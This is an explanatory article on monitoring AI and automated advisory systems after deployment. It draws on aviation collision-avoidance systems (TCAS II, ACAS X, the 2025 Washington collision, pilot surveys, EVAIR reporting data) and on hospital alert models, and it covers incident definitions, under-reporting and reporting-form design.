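# Monitoring AI advisory systems for incidents after deployment in safety-critical operations

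## Advisory systems, incidents and why they are watched in service

An advisory system gives warnings or recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. Airliners carry one that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some hospitals use models that score each patient's risk of getting worse and alert a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Driver-assistance systems in cars warn of obstacles ahead. Harm can come from the system, the person, or miscommunication between them, so testing the software alone covers only part of the risk.

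An incident is an event in service that caused or could have caused harm, and to which the system's advice or lack of advice may have contributed. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Operators, manufacturers and regulators look for incidents once a system is in ordinary use. They collect users' reports, analyse flight recordings and software logs, and replay recorded events through the system's logic. Airborne collision avoidance has the fullest public documentation of this work.

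### Five links from input to outcome

Advice works through a chain of five links: the input, the advice itself, the user noticing it, the user's response and the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes a tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding. The scan is the input. The advice is a highlighted suspect region with a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician has to notice the flag, then respond by treating the patient, ordering another look or dismissing the flag. The outcome is what happens to the patient.

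An incident can start at any of these links:

- Input: the hospital buys a new scanner, and its images differ from those the developers used.
- Advice: the tool gives a real haemorrhage a score below the alert threshold, or flags a harmless artefact.
- Notice: the flag sits in a list that no one opens for two hours.
- Response: the clinician dismisses a correct flag, perhaps after a run of wrong ones, or accepts a wrong flag and orders a needless procedure.
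- Outcome: tool and clinician both do their part, and no operating theatre is free.

Harm does not show which step went wrong, and a step can go wrong without causing harm. If the tool misses a haemorrhage that the radiologist then finds unaided, the patient is fine and a register of injuries does not record the miss. On a busier night, the radiologist might miss it too, and the patient could die.

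### How TCAS II works

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II (traffic alert and collision avoidance system). The international name for systems of this type is ACAS. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control, as a backup. About once a second, it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, radios that reply with an identity and an altitude. The time a reply takes gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

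Engineers wrote the logic by hand as fixed rules. The Air Current, an aviation news site, summarizes the rules as determining whether there is a hazard, whether the pilot should climb or descend, and at what rate. TCAS measures the hazard mainly in time, as distance divided by closing speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives one threshold in its 2026 report on a collision near Washington. During descent below 900 feet above the ground, TCAS alerts the crew when the other aircraft is about 20 seconds from its closest point or 0.3 nautical miles away, whichever comes first.

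The milder alert is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", the symbol of the other aircraft turns yellow, and the pilots look for it. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction on vertical speed, such as "climb" or "level off". Red and green arcs appear on the vertical speed scale, and the pilot flies out of the red range into the green. TCAS II never issues instructions to turn. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

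The logic assumes a pilot who begins to respond within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of about 0.25 g. A later response gives the aircraft less time to gain height. Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets a "climb" advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, a rate it takes about three seconds to reach at 0.25 g. By the closest approach, it gains about 460 feet if the pilot starts after 5 seconds, but about 335 feet if the pilot starts after 10.

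The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects crews to comply promptly with a resolution advisory (RA), a stronger obligation than the word "advisory" suggests, though the pilot keeps authority over the flight. Compliance means following the advice within a stated time and tolerance. The Air Current reported FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with climb advisories and 70% with descend advisories.

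### One collision, two warning systems

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB reconstructed the last half minute in enough detail to trace the advice step by step.

TCAS received adequate input. The helicopter was not broadcasting by ADS-B Out, a radio signal that sends an aircraft's GPS position every second, but its transponder answered interrogations. The jet's TCAS therefore had the helicopter's range, altitude and approximate bearing. It gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was 448 feet above the ground. The aircraft were then about 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, a distance they would cover in about 18 seconds.

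No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II blocks all of them below 900 feet on descent. If the jet had been 50 feet lower, TCAS would also have suppressed the spoken traffic advisory and shown only the text. The cockpit recorder captured the words "Traffic, traffic". The crew did not acknowledge them aloud or discuss looking for the traffic, and the recording does not show whether they noticed the warning. Even if they did, a traffic advisory contains no instruction to manoeuvre. About one second before impact, the elevators moved to nearly full nose-up.

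The control tower also had an advisory system. A conflict alert reached the controller 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and 17 seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The alert worked and the controller responded to it, but part of his instruction did not reach the crew. An investigator who filed the event only under "TCAS" would leave out the tower's alert and the blocked instruction.

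### ACAS X and systems learned from data

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, gets its advice in a different way. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, on the principle: a numeric lookup table, which the designers optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace. In outline, a computer solves this equation for every situation the table covers:

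J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

Here s is a situation, described by the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the seconds left until the closest approach and any advice already on display. The letter a is a possible piece of advice, including "none". The designers set the penalty c, which is very high for a near collision and much lower for an alert or a change of instruction. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and it allows for the other aircraft changing its climb or descent at any moment. J is the lowest expected total penalty from there on. The computer works backwards from the closest approach and stores the results, and in flight the unit looks up the advice with the lowest expected total penalty.

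Both the NTSB and The Air Current loosely describe this as machine learning. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA briefing for manufacturers, uses the term "optimized resolution logic", which fits better because people chose the costs and specified the model, and the table follows from them.

Developers of most medical AI, by contrast, train a model on many past cases with known results, adjusting its parameters until its output matches them. After an incident, a reviewer can trace a TCAS II advisory to a rule, and an ACAS X advisory to the stored costs of the alternatives. A learned model usually has neither, so the reviewer has to look for the cause in the training data.

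ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, is not yet in airline service. The NTSB states that no operational ACAS Xa systems have been deployed, although the International Federation of Airworthiness has described it as "in the field today". The FAA published its equipment standard in 2020, and European rules have allowed the system since March 2025. Before then, according to the NTSB, Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that European authorities could not certify. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research programme, had expected voluntary use to begin between 2020 and 2023. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN in 2026 to expect ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because current US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types.

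Legislation could bring that forward. The NTSB has recommended ACAS X for new and existing aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* (Funk, 2026) reports that leading senators announced a deal in November 2026 on a narrower requirement, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. Congress had not yet passed the bill. For now, evidence on ACAS Xa comes from simulation, and evidence from airline service concerns TCAS II.

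### Correct, false, nuisance and missed alerts

An alert is correct if the danger it warns of exists, and false if it does not. A missed alert occurs when the system should have given advice in a dangerous situation but gave none. A nuisance alert meets the system's own rules, but the user or a reviewer judges it unnecessary. A typical case is an airliner climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Its crew intends to level off, but TCAS has only the climb rate to work from and may issue an RA to the aircraft above.

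Suppressing unwanted alerts can create missed ones. The altitude limit that kept TCAS from issuing an RA at Washington dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground set off RAs in arriving aircraft. The NTSB notes that modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, yet nobody adjusted the limit. TCAS performed as designed that night, so a reviewer who compares its behavior with the specification will find no fault, while one who starts from the danger to the aircraft can still classify the absent RA as a missed alert.

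Monitoring can also underrate a system by counting harmless silences as missed alerts. In the simulations for EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories (RAs) than TCAS II. When aircraft passed very close, ACAS Xa issued an RA in 85% of encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The encounters in which it stayed silent all involved very slow convergence, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them.

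When a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate system produces many false alerts. Suppose a hypothetical hospital model scores 10,000 patients, 2% of whom will deteriorate. It flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who will remain stable (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 160 correct | 40 missed | 200 |
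| Patient stays stable | 980 false | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts (14%) are correct, so a nurse answers about seven alerts to find one patient in trouble. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the model is correct for 89.8% of patients, while a model that never gave an alert would be correct for 98%.

The table also does not show that missed patients are harder to find than alerts. The log records all 1,140 alerts but none of the 40 missed patients, so someone has to find those patients by reviewing outcomes. The labels can overlap. If the team is already treating a patient, an alert about that patient is correct, but the nurse may still call it a nuisance.

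### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Incident counts need to be compared with exposure, the amount of use in which the incidents occurred, such as flight hours, patients scored or miles driven. The worst events are too rare to test for directly. If a system runs for N hours without a given event, the 95% upper limit on the event's hourly rate is about 3/N. Showing at that confidence level that an event happens less than once in 100 million flight hours therefore takes about 300 million flight hours without it.

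EUROCONTROL tested ACAS Xa on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It generated the encounters with a statistical model built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, recorded in 2015 and 2016 and on one day in 2018. Such a model can produce variations on the recorded traffic, but not types of traffic that did not yet exist. EUROCONTROL recommended ACAS Xa for European operations and, in the same document, called for monitoring in service to deal with unknown risks in future operations. A hospital model tried on a few thousand past patients has been tested far less, so it certainly needs monitoring in service too.

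Testers also have to guess how pilots will behave. The simulated pilots either followed the standard response or ignored the RA. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when both pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer when one of them did not. Real crews also respond late, too weakly or in the wrong direction, so the actual benefit depends on how often they respond in each way, which can be learned only from service data. Pilots' behaviour may also change with the system. The Air Current cites research in which pilots were more willing to act on an RA when there were fewer nuisance alerts, though it adds that nobody has a definitive explanation for the present compliance rates.

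An advisory system can perform worse in a new setting than it did in testing, even if the software has no fault. If the invented hospital model is used on a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate instead of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of correct alerts falls from 14% to about 7.5%. Updates also matter, because years of service without incidents under one version are weaker evidence about the next. TCAS II, for example, has gone through versions 6.04a, 7.0 and 7.1, the last of which changed both the RA logic and the wording of alerts.

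A model's advice can also degrade through drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. A replacement scanner changes the inputs of the head-CT tool. For a model that predicts deterioration, a new treatment can change what the same blood values mean for the patient. Neither event produces an error message. Hand-written systems also need their operating conditions monitored, because the traffic around an aircraft can change while the rules of TCAS II remain fixed.

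### What monitoring has to find out

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes the international reference on these systems, the *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Manual* (2021). The manual gives guidance on correct operation, operational monitoring and personnel training. Monitoring supports the other two by showing where equipment or training falls short.

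The first thing to monitor is whether the equipment is working at all. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil. The Embraer's pilots had not realised that their transponder and TCAS were off, and neither crew received an advisory. Maggard reports that such events led the FAA to define a "missing RA", one that does not occur or comes late when a threat is present, and to rate it hazardous, a grade more severe than a false RA. He also reports that some applicants for certification still classed an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or as having no effect on safety. Pilots' reports alone will not catch such a loss, because a failed unit looks much the same to a crew as having no traffic nearby.

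Monitoring must also check whether the advice fits the procedures around it, as the level-off alerts show. It must also detect hazards that no one has listed. The Army had no flight data monitoring programme for helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Its safety staff did not know that its helicopters routinely flew above their authorised altitudes and came close to other aircraft.

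Users cannot monitor these systems by themselves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the radiologist who corrects one wrong output, the developer who tracks a model's performance over many cases, and the compliance officer who can order retraining. Each needs different data, some of which does not last. The NTSB has asked the FAA for a process to notify those involved in a near collision or a resolution advisory (RA) while the relevant recordings still exist.

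## Reports, questionnaires and surveys of users

A flight recorder can show that an aircraft kept descending after a "climb" advisory, but not why. *TCAS RA not Followed* (Blajev, 2017), a study for EUROCONTROL, describes a business jet that did this on approach. The crew could see the other aircraft, a small Cessna, but had not realised that it was descending too. After 13 seconds TCAS changed its advice from "climb" to "descend", and the two aircraft passed at the same level, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the first advisory would have given them more than 250 feet of vertical separation.

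### Event reports, surveys and observers

An event report is an account that a user files after an occurrence. It can cover what the user saw, how they understood the advice and what they meant to do, but its facts may be wrong. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9* describes an encounter between three aircraft in which the crew of the middle one received a TCAS "climb" advisory and reported traffic 500 feet below. The aircraft 500 feet away was actually above them, and the lower one was more than 1,500 feet below. EUROCONTROL conjectures that the altitude labels on the display may have overlapped, or that the crew may have expected the nearer aircraft to be below because the advisory was to climb. Although the report is wrong about the traffic, it is the only evidence of what the crew believed during the climb.

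In a survey, many users answer the same questions, including people who have never filed a report. Researchers can use the answers to compare occasions when users followed the advice with occasions when they did not, whereas incident reports mostly cover occasions when something went wrong. However, users have to remember events from months or years earlier, and investigators usually cannot match an anonymous answer to a recording.

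A trained observer can note things that users do without realizing it, such as silencing an alert before reading it. But the observer sees only what happens during the visit, and people may behave differently when watched. Observation is also too slow for studying rare advice. Blajev cites one European short-haul airline whose aircraft received an RA about once in 3,300 flights, so an observer in the cockpit would have to sit through thousands of flights to see a handful. A simulator can produce RAs on demand. Observation is much more practical on a hospital ward, where alerts may come several times a shift.

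### What to ask pilots and controllers

ICAO's manual on collision avoidance includes sample report forms for pilots and controllers. The questions in EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey, which Blajev lists, show in detail what a pilot can usefully be asked about an RA:

- **The reporter's role.** Was the reporter captain or first officer, and were they flying the aircraft? The other pilot may have seen the event differently.
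- **The state of the flight.** Was the autopilot on, at what height did the RA come, and which version of TCAS was installed?
- **Warning beforehand.** Did a traffic advisory come first, and did the pilots discuss it? A recorder captures the advisory, but a discussion survives only if someone secures the voice recording.
- **The advice.** What type of RA was it, did it change, and to what? A crew can respond correctly to the first instruction and miss the second.
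- **The response.** Who decided whether to follow the RA, how did the pilot fly it, and what did the crew do if they did not follow it?
- **The reason.** The survey offered 20 reasons for not following an RA, including a contrary instruction from air traffic control, nearness to the ground and distrust of TCAS.
- **Communication.** Did the crew tell the controller?

Controllers need different questions because they may see an aircraft leave its assigned altitude before they learn why. Their form should cover when the crew reported the RA, whether the controller gave an instruction that contradicted the RA, and whether the manoeuvre brought the aircraft near a third aircraft. Flight data from a single aircraft may not contain any of this information.

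### The NASA study of 174 reports

In July 1992, while US airlines were still installing TCAS II, the FAA and the NTSB asked NASA to analyse TCAS reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers voluntarily send free-text accounts. Mellone and Frank (1993), in *The U.S. Air Traffic Control System Wrestles with the Influence of TCAS*, drew 174 reports at random from 780 covering January 1992 to March 1993. Pilots had filed 109 of them and controllers 51, and both had reported the same incident in the other 14.

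Experienced pilots and controllers coded each report on nine points. These included what the pilot did, when the pilot told the controller, how the controller reacted, whether TCAS had prevented or caused an incident, and whether there was any sign of a dispute between pilot and controller.

The pilots had changed altitude by 628 feet on average, and in one case by 1,600 feet. The designers had expected 200 to 300 feet, and training videos had given pilots and controllers the same figure. A deviation of 1,000 feet can put an aircraft at an altitude another aircraft is using. In 93 of the reports, the pilot told the controller only after responding to the RA. The coders found signs of friction between pilots and controllers over TCAS in about a quarter of the reports.

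People who filed reports credited TCAS with preventing 52 near mid-air collisions. They also blamed it for 2 near mid-air collisions, 22 losses of standard separation and 37 cases of extra work for controllers. One controller said TCAS had resolved a conflict after a gap in the radar's altitude updates made an airliner appear level when it was not. Other reports described pilots using the traffic display to maintain their own spacing behind other aircraft, which the pilots' union warned against. Controllers could not have detected this use from the spacing shown on radar.

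The sample was drawn at random from the reports, not from all resolution advisories. A pilot who strays 1,600 feet has more reason to file a report than one who moves 200 feet, so the average deviation is probably too high. However, Mellone and Frank add that FAA data also showed an average more than double the expected change. The count of prevented collisions is weaker evidence, because it depends on what the people reporting thought would have happened without TCAS. The study also cannot give an incident rate. Reports rose sharply between 1990 and 1992, but so did the number of aircraft with TCAS.

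Even so, the study found that the training did not match the actual manoeuvres and that people used the display in a way its designers had not intended. A sample of reports does not need to be representative to reveal problems of this kind.

### The 2017 survey of pilots

By the time of the 2017 study, EUROCONTROL wanted to know how often pilots did not follow RAs, and existing estimates ranged from 1% to 35%. Blajev reports that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, arrived at 1% for Europe and 4% worldwide by searching databases for key words. Such a search finds only events that someone has reported and described in the expected terms. The 35% estimate came from data collected in 2011 on en-route flights. It included every inappropriate vertical speed, as well as 11% with no reaction and 3% in the opposite direction.

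EUROCONTROL and IATA ran an anonymous online survey of 55 questions about the previous five years. Responses came from 3,800 pilots in 95 countries. Of these, 1,387 had experienced a resolution advisory (RA), and 1,321 of them continued to the next questions. Among those who continued, 194 pilots (14.7%) reported a situation where the crew could not follow an RA or did not follow it precisely.

The share of RAs not followed is lower, because some pilots had experienced several. The 1,321 pilots reported one, two, or "three or more" RAs each:

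760 × 1 + 395 × 2 + 166 × 3 = 2,048

Blajev estimated in the same way that crews had not followed 229 of these RAs, or about 11%. Both totals count answers of "three or more" as three, so the true numbers could be higher. EUROCONTROL's poster *TCAS RA Not Followed* confuses the two measures and states that pilots did not follow 15% of RAs.

The survey asked pilots about RAs they had followed as well as those they had not, which allows a comparison:

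| Share of answers | RA followed | RA not followed |
|---|---|---|
| RA came below 3,000 feet | 13.5% | 46.4% |
| Traffic advisory came first | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Pilot was flying manually | 25.0% | 30.2% |
| Reporter was a first officer | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Reporter was not flying the aircraft | 35.8% | 43.4% |

Height has by far the largest effect on whether pilots follow a resolution advisory (RA). At low level, pilots often see the other aircraft and decide to keep clear of it by eye. Seeing the traffic was the main reason for not following an RA, given in 45% of answers. In 15%, the RA ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11%, the aircraft was close to the ground. These percentages are based on only about 130 answers.

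*TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, sorts the reasons further. About 38% might be legitimate, such as nearness to terrain, a higher-priority alert or an RA that was too short. Seeing the other aircraft accounts for about 70% of the rest. It does not count as legitimate because a crew can see an aircraft and still misjudge where it is going, as the case of the business jet and the Cessna shows. Unlike a compliance rate alone, this finding gives a training department something to act on.

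The 11% figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests. Nobody knows how many pilots received the invitation and ignored it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *TCAS Resolution Advisory Safety Study* (2016), one of the invitations, told pilots that the concern was RAs that crews had not followed, which may have attracted some pilots and deterred others. Two pilots from the same cockpit could report the same event. Pilots also judged their own compliance, and a pilot who climbed too slowly may remember having followed the RA. In a EUROCONTROL radar analysis reported by FlightGlobal, which included vertical rate in its definition of compliance, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%. The survey is therefore better evidence of why pilots do not follow RAs than of how often they fail to follow them.

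### Why incidents go unreported

Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that reach the register. Fear of blame is the most obvious cause. Blajev points out that many respondents were admitting to a breach of ICAO and company rules. Of the 194 pilots who said they had been in a situation where a resolution advisory (RA) was not followed, 55 would not say how many times, even anonymously. First officers and pilots who were not flying made up a larger share of the reports on RAs not followed. Blajev suggests that junior officers are more willing to report what someone else did.

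Workload is another cause of under-reporting. A crew that has just avoided another aircraft still has to fly the approach, and a nurse who answers an alert has other patients. Each extra question adds to the work of reporting, and Blajev lists the length of the survey among the likely reasons people abandoned it. A duty to report everything can make this worse. Brooker (2006) argues in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting* that a scheme with no lower limit on severity would probably lead to massive under-reporting.

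Users also cannot report what they have not noticed. Only two pilots in the 2017 survey said they had not followed an RA because they failed to detect it. Such failures may be rare, or most pilots who miss an RA may never learn of it. This problem is greater when a medical model fails to flag a finding. In the head-CT example, a doctor is unlikely to report the missing flag at the time, whether they find the haemorrhage unaided or miss it.

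Local reporting practice can affect incident counts much more than any plausible difference in safety, so a low count may simply mean that people do not report. Brooker compared air traffic control reports of collision-avoidance events in 2003 with the hours flown under control in each country. Belgium had 42 reports in 108,000 hours and France had 21 in about 2 million. At the Belgian rate, France would have had about 780. Eighteen countries in the comparison, including Spain and Italy, had none on record. Brooker allows for some real differences, since countries may filter out minor events and some incidents occur outside controlled airspace, but asks whether some of these countries can be ten times safer than others.

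### Manual and automatic counts in EVAIR

Data from EUROCONTROL's voluntary scheme, EVAIR, can be used to estimate the gap. Airlines and air traffic control organisations send reports, which EUROCONTROL calls manual data. Separately, ground radars pick up the RA downlink, the radio message that an aircraft's transponder sends when TCAS issues an RA.

EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin N°11* gives a rate of 0.82 manual RA reports per 10,000 flights in 2012. At about 26,000 flights a day, that is roughly 780 reports across Europe that year. The automatic system covered only 12 radars from two air traffic control organisations. Its analysis of pilot responses included 434 short RAs, 38% of the total, which implies about 1,140 RAs in all. The automatic system therefore recorded more RAs in part of European airspace than were reported manually across all of Europe.

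That comparison does not give a reporting rate, because the radar data include military aircraft and can count both aircraft in one encounter. EUROCONTROL also does not give the number of flights within range of those radars. A comparison per flight is more useful:

| Source | What it counts | Events per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| EVAIR, 2011 | Reported RA incidents, Europe | 0.65 |
| EVAIR, 2012 | Reported RA incidents, Europe | 0.82 |
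| EVAIR, 2015–2019 | Airlines' RA reports, Europe | 0.42–0.55 |
| IATA's STEADES database, summer 2011 | Airlines' TCAS reports, worldwide | 3.75 |
| One European short-haul airline | RAs received | about 3.0 |

EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 22* gives the figures for 2015 to 2019. If the short-haul airline is typical, EVAIR received about 27% of RAs in 2012 and between 14% and 18% in the later period. One airline is weak evidence for a European estimate, so the safest conclusion is that most RAs never reached EVAIR.

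Pilots are probably not the main source of the loss. EUROCONTROL explains that airlines send EVAIR mainly the reports they want air traffic control to answer, whereas airlines in STEADES agree to pass on all their safety reports. The STEADES rate is close to six times EVAIR's for 2011 and of the same order as the short-haul airline's RA rate. STEADES covers different regions and can count one event twice, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that many pilots report RAs to their airlines, which then do not pass the reports on.

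The reports that are filed are unrepresentative. Most manual RA reports concern the en-route phase, while the radars record most RAs in the busy airspace around airports. EUROCONTROL warns that manual reports emphasise the more significant events and depend on memory, and it recommends using automatically collected data to describe typical performance.

Trends in manual reports are not reliable either. Manual reports per flight rose by about a quarter from 2011 to 2012, although the number of airlines reporting RAs fell from 52 to 45. Valid radar detections fell by 10% over the same period, with one fewer radar. EUROCONTROL suggests that the upgrade to TCAS version 7.1 may explain the rise in reports, since earlier upgrades had the same effect. Crews may have received more RAs, or the new version may have made them more inclined to report.

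Automatically collected data also need checking. In 2012, about 83% of the recorded downlink events contained only erroneous messages, many of them from a few aircraft with faulty equipment. A raw count of events would have been useless, but EUROCONTROL could easily filter out the erroneous ones.

### Does protection from blame work?

Reporting schemes usually offer confidentiality, protection from punishment, or both. EVAIR removes identifying details and uses the data only to improve safety. Flybe, a British regional airline that sent EVAIR reports every day, told its staff that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they had reported. It made an exception for reckless or malicious conduct, and treated failure to report a safety matter as serious misconduct.

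EUROCONTROL praises Flybe's reporting culture but publishes no comparison of reporting before and after the policy. An airline with a good safety culture may have both a lenient policy and many reports without one causing the other. The anonymous survey offers some indirect support for a causal link. It found that an estimated 11% of RAs were not followed, compared with 1% to 4% in keyword searches of existing databases. Part of that difference must come from the survey's direct question and broader definition.

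EUROCONTROL calls feedback one of the main motives for voluntary reporting. Between 2009 and 2011, airlines asked EVAIR, its voluntary reporting scheme, to obtain answers on about 1,064 occurrences and received 753. The time to get feedback fell from 67 days in 2015 to 16 in 2019, yet reports other than those on GPS failures fell from 3.94 to 2.77 per 10,000 flights. Faster answers did not visibly bring in more reports, but these figures don't show that feedback fails, because the number of incidents that occurred is unknown.

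Confidentiality can also obstruct safety reviews. Brooker quotes EUROCONTROL's own performance reviewers, who could not obtain safety information from individual countries because of the rules on publication. They accepted that a scheme should protect the person who reports, but saw no reason to keep a country's compliance with reporting requirements secret. A hospital scheme could apply the same principle by withholding the nurse's name while publishing the number of reports per ward and per software version.

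### Reporting a hospital alert

Medical AI has no cross-product equivalent of the RA downlink, so staff reports matter more. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) asks British departments to report AI incidents both through their existing system, such as Datix, and through the medicines and devices regulator's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. An adverse incident is an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis a person could receive. This definition covers a wrong flag that sends a patient for a needless scan, even if the scan does no harm.

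Using the existing system saves staff from learning another one. But if its form has no field for AI, a later search will find only the reports that happen to name the software, which is the weakness of IATA's key-word searches. According to the College's guidance, British regulations already require departments to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, listing the company, product, current version, year of first installation and year in which the current version entered use. An incident form could take these details from the inventory automatically, which would solve part of the problem.

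The rest of the form should ask for what the computer cannot supply. For an alert that a patient may be deteriorating, a short form modelled on the aviation questions might look like this:

| Item | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Patient, product, software version and time of alert (filled in automatically) | Staff should not spend time copying data, and version numbers copied by hand will contain errors. |
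| Did the system give an alert, give one late, or give none? | "None" allows staff to report a missed alert. |
| When and where did you first see it? | The log may show when the alert appeared, but not when someone read it. |
| What did you think of the patient's condition before you saw it? | This separates an alert that added information from one that repeated what staff knew. |
| What did you understand the alert to mean? | A correct alert can fail because its wording is unclear. |
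| What did you do, and why? (Options: acted; already treating; disagreed; too busy; other) | The same dismissal can reflect good judgement, overload or distrust. |
| Did another alert, a colleague or a protocol point the other way? | Conflicting advice needs a different remedy from a wrong score. |
| Was anything unusual about the patient, equipment or workflow? | The answer can reveal use outside the intended patient group, or a recent change. |
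| What happened to the patient? (Options: no effect; could have caused harm; changed care; injury) | Near misses and altered treatment count as incidents, as well as injuries. |
| May the safety team contact you, and do you want to hear the result? | A follow-up question can resolve an unclear report, and the reporter learns what came of it. |

This form is a sketch, and a hospital would need to test it with staff before relying on it. The form should not appear after every alert. The hypothetical model in the previous section gave 1,140 alerts for 10,000 patients, and at two minutes per form, staff would spend 38 hours completing them. Staff could instead complete a form when they suspect an incident, and the hospital could request one for a random 5% of alerts, or 57 forms. The random sample would show how staff handle ordinary alerts, which voluntary reports rarely describe. Staff must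 also be able to open the form from the patient's record, because a missed alert leaves nothing on the screen to click.

The College notes that regular surveys of users can give early warning of problems that formal audits miss. For example, a survey might show that night staff have stopped reading the alerts, which no single nurse would think of as an incident.

A hospital can also measure its own under-reporting. Under IATA's *Guidance Assessment of Pilot Compliance to TCAS*, an airline reviewing an RA checks whether the crew filed a report. A hospital could likewise sample alerts from the log, review the patients' records to see which cases met the definition of an incident, and count how many of those staff had reported. If 40 cases met the definition and staff had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate would be 25%. For missed alerts, the hospital has to sample patients who deteriorated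 instead.

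## Recorded flight and radar data on collision-avoidance advice

Aircraft, radars and radio receivers record events whether or not anyone reports them, but each recording covers only some of the steps between input and outcome. The choices analysts make when they turn recordings into incident counts can also change a result as much as the pilots' behaviour does.

### The UK trial of 1989

In January 1989 a British Airways Boeing 737 began flying passengers with a prototype TCAS II on board, in a trial organised by the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Howson (1992), in *TCAS II*, considers the trial's main achievement to be the number of events captured both in the air and on the ground. Whenever TCAS gave an advisory, a recorder on the aircraft saved the data from 15 seconds before it began until 10 seconds after it ended. A radar in Essex also tracked the 737 and the aircraft around it, and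 researchers ran the tracks through a model of TCAS to see which advisories it would produce.

The organisers had wanted crews to use TCAS fully in the last stage, but the prototype's software lacked the documentation needed for certification. Crews could use only a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories (RAs). They did so for two weeks, because the manufacturer could no longer support the prototype. The trial therefore provides no evidence on how airline pilots respond to RAs, but it shows how well the two kinds of record agree.

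The model produced 77 traffic advisories against aircraft that reported their altitude, and 43 of them matched an advisory recorded on the aircraft's discs. Lost recordings probably explain much of the shortfall. Howson estimates that full discs and faulty equipment left 172.5 of the 605.3 flight hours unrecorded. At that rate, lost recordings would account for about 22 of the 34 unmatched advisories. The radar data also helped to locate the gaps, because a run of advisories from the model with none on the discs suggested that the recorder had stopped.

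The onboard count also needed correcting. The discs held 295 traffic advisories, but the prototype had a software error, and rerunning the data through the correct version removed 72. Another 20 were duplicates, created when TCAS lost track of an aircraft and then treated it as new. That left 203, or about one every 2.1 hours. Among the 108 encounters with adequate position data, only 5 fell clearly short of normal separation.

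RAs were much rarer. The recorder captured three and the rerun added a fourth, which gives one per 108 hours. Howson draws no firm conclusion from so few. The recorder's clock had failed during one of them, so nobody knows when or where it happened.

Test flights against a second aircraft had already exposed a more serious problem. Because of a fault in the connection between TCAS and the vertical speed indicators, the pilots' instruments did not always show the RA recorded on the discs. A reviewer with only the discs would have assumed that the pilots saw the right instruction.

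### What each kind of recording shows

| Source | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS recorder | The other aircraft as TCAS measured it, and the advice | Whether the display worked, and whether the crew noticed |
| Flight data recorder | The aircraft's movements and the pilots' control inputs | Why the pilots acted as they did |
| RA downlink | The type of RA, the other aircraft, and the end of the RA | Traffic advisories, and the exact time |
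| Radar tracks | The paths of both aircraft and the distance between them | Brief changes between radar updates |
| Radio-frequency receiver | Whether transponders and TCAS units exchange correct messages | Anything that happens in the cockpit |
| Voice recording | What the crew and controller said, and any spoken alert | Anything they noticed but did not mention |

In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely copies recorded data from ordinary flights and searches it with software for events such as RAs. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with EUROCONTROL, gives airlines a method for using this data to judge how crews responded. The airline also knows who was flying and can ask them what happened.

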